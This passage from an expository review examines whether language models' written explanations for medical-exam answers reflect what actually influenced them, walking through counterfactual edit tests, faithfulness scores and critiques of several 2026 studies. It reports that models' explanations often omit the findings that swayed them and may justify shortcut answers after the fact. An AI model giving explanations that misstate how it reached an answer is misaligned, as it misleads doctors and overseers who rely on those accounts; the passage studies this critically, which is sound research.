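Here *p* is the fraction of the time the model chose an option before the edit, and *q* is the fraction afterwards. If a model chooses chlamydia 80% of the time and tuberculosis 20%, and splits evenly once the mention of unprotected sex is removed, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.22. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each finding as an influence.

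GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, so the ranking means little, but all three models' explanations seem only loosely related to what influenced their answers.

In one case, a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses treatment, and the question is about her long-term care. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers most (0.32), but none of Claude's explanations cited it. Almost all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10. But the sentence about her mental state also reports the anorexia, so GPT-4o's edit may have removed more than intended.

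In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and the share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

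That reading is doubtful because models are more often wrong when they are unsure, and an unsure answer can change after almost any edit, or after none. When the team asked each question ten times, a model gave its most common answer in about 88% of runs on average. If they used the same settings for the deletions, at least 12% of answers would have changed with nothing removed, which is about half of the 23.3%.

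Bolla and colleagues' worked example has the same problem. A newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, and GPT-4o mini lists "DiGeorge syndrome" among its reasons. That phrase is the model's diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as printed, so there was nothing to delete. The answer still changed, and the researchers counted the concept as a genuine cause.

Afolabi and colleagues also removed findings. They had models quote the words in the question that each reasoning step was based on, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. As with ContextCite, when the answer stayed the same, the model may have ignored the finding, or the rest of the case may have pointed to the same answer.

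They also write that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which is misleading. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, but the models had few wrong answers to begin with. ChatGPT-5's results work out to about 3 answers corrected and 5 made wrong per 100 questions, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall.

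### How much does a good explanation prove?

The most encouraging evidence comes from testing whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short profiles, including those of heart, diabetes and breast cancer patients, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar real profile that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

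gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 80% right without the explanation and 85% right with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, a gain of 25%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, so the explanations seem to contain information about how the model decides. But between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the model's next answer wrong. The profiles were also much simpler than a MedQA case, with about ten features each and only two possible answers.

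An explanation can be useful to a doctor even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, physicians gained more from a model's step-by-step reasoning than from a list of possible diagnoses, apparently because they could better judge whether the model's answer was right. For that purpose, the doctor only needs to be able to check the reasoning against the patient.

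A written explanation reveals more about how a model used the case when it contains an error. If a model writes that the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome has normal reflexes, it either misread the case or made a mistake in writing the explanation. If it correctly writes that he has no reflexes, it may still have reached its answer by a shortcut.

Researchers can test a model by editing the findings mentioned in the correct explanation and seeing whether the answer changes. Highlighted passages like those in DiReCT would also show them which findings physicians expect to matter.
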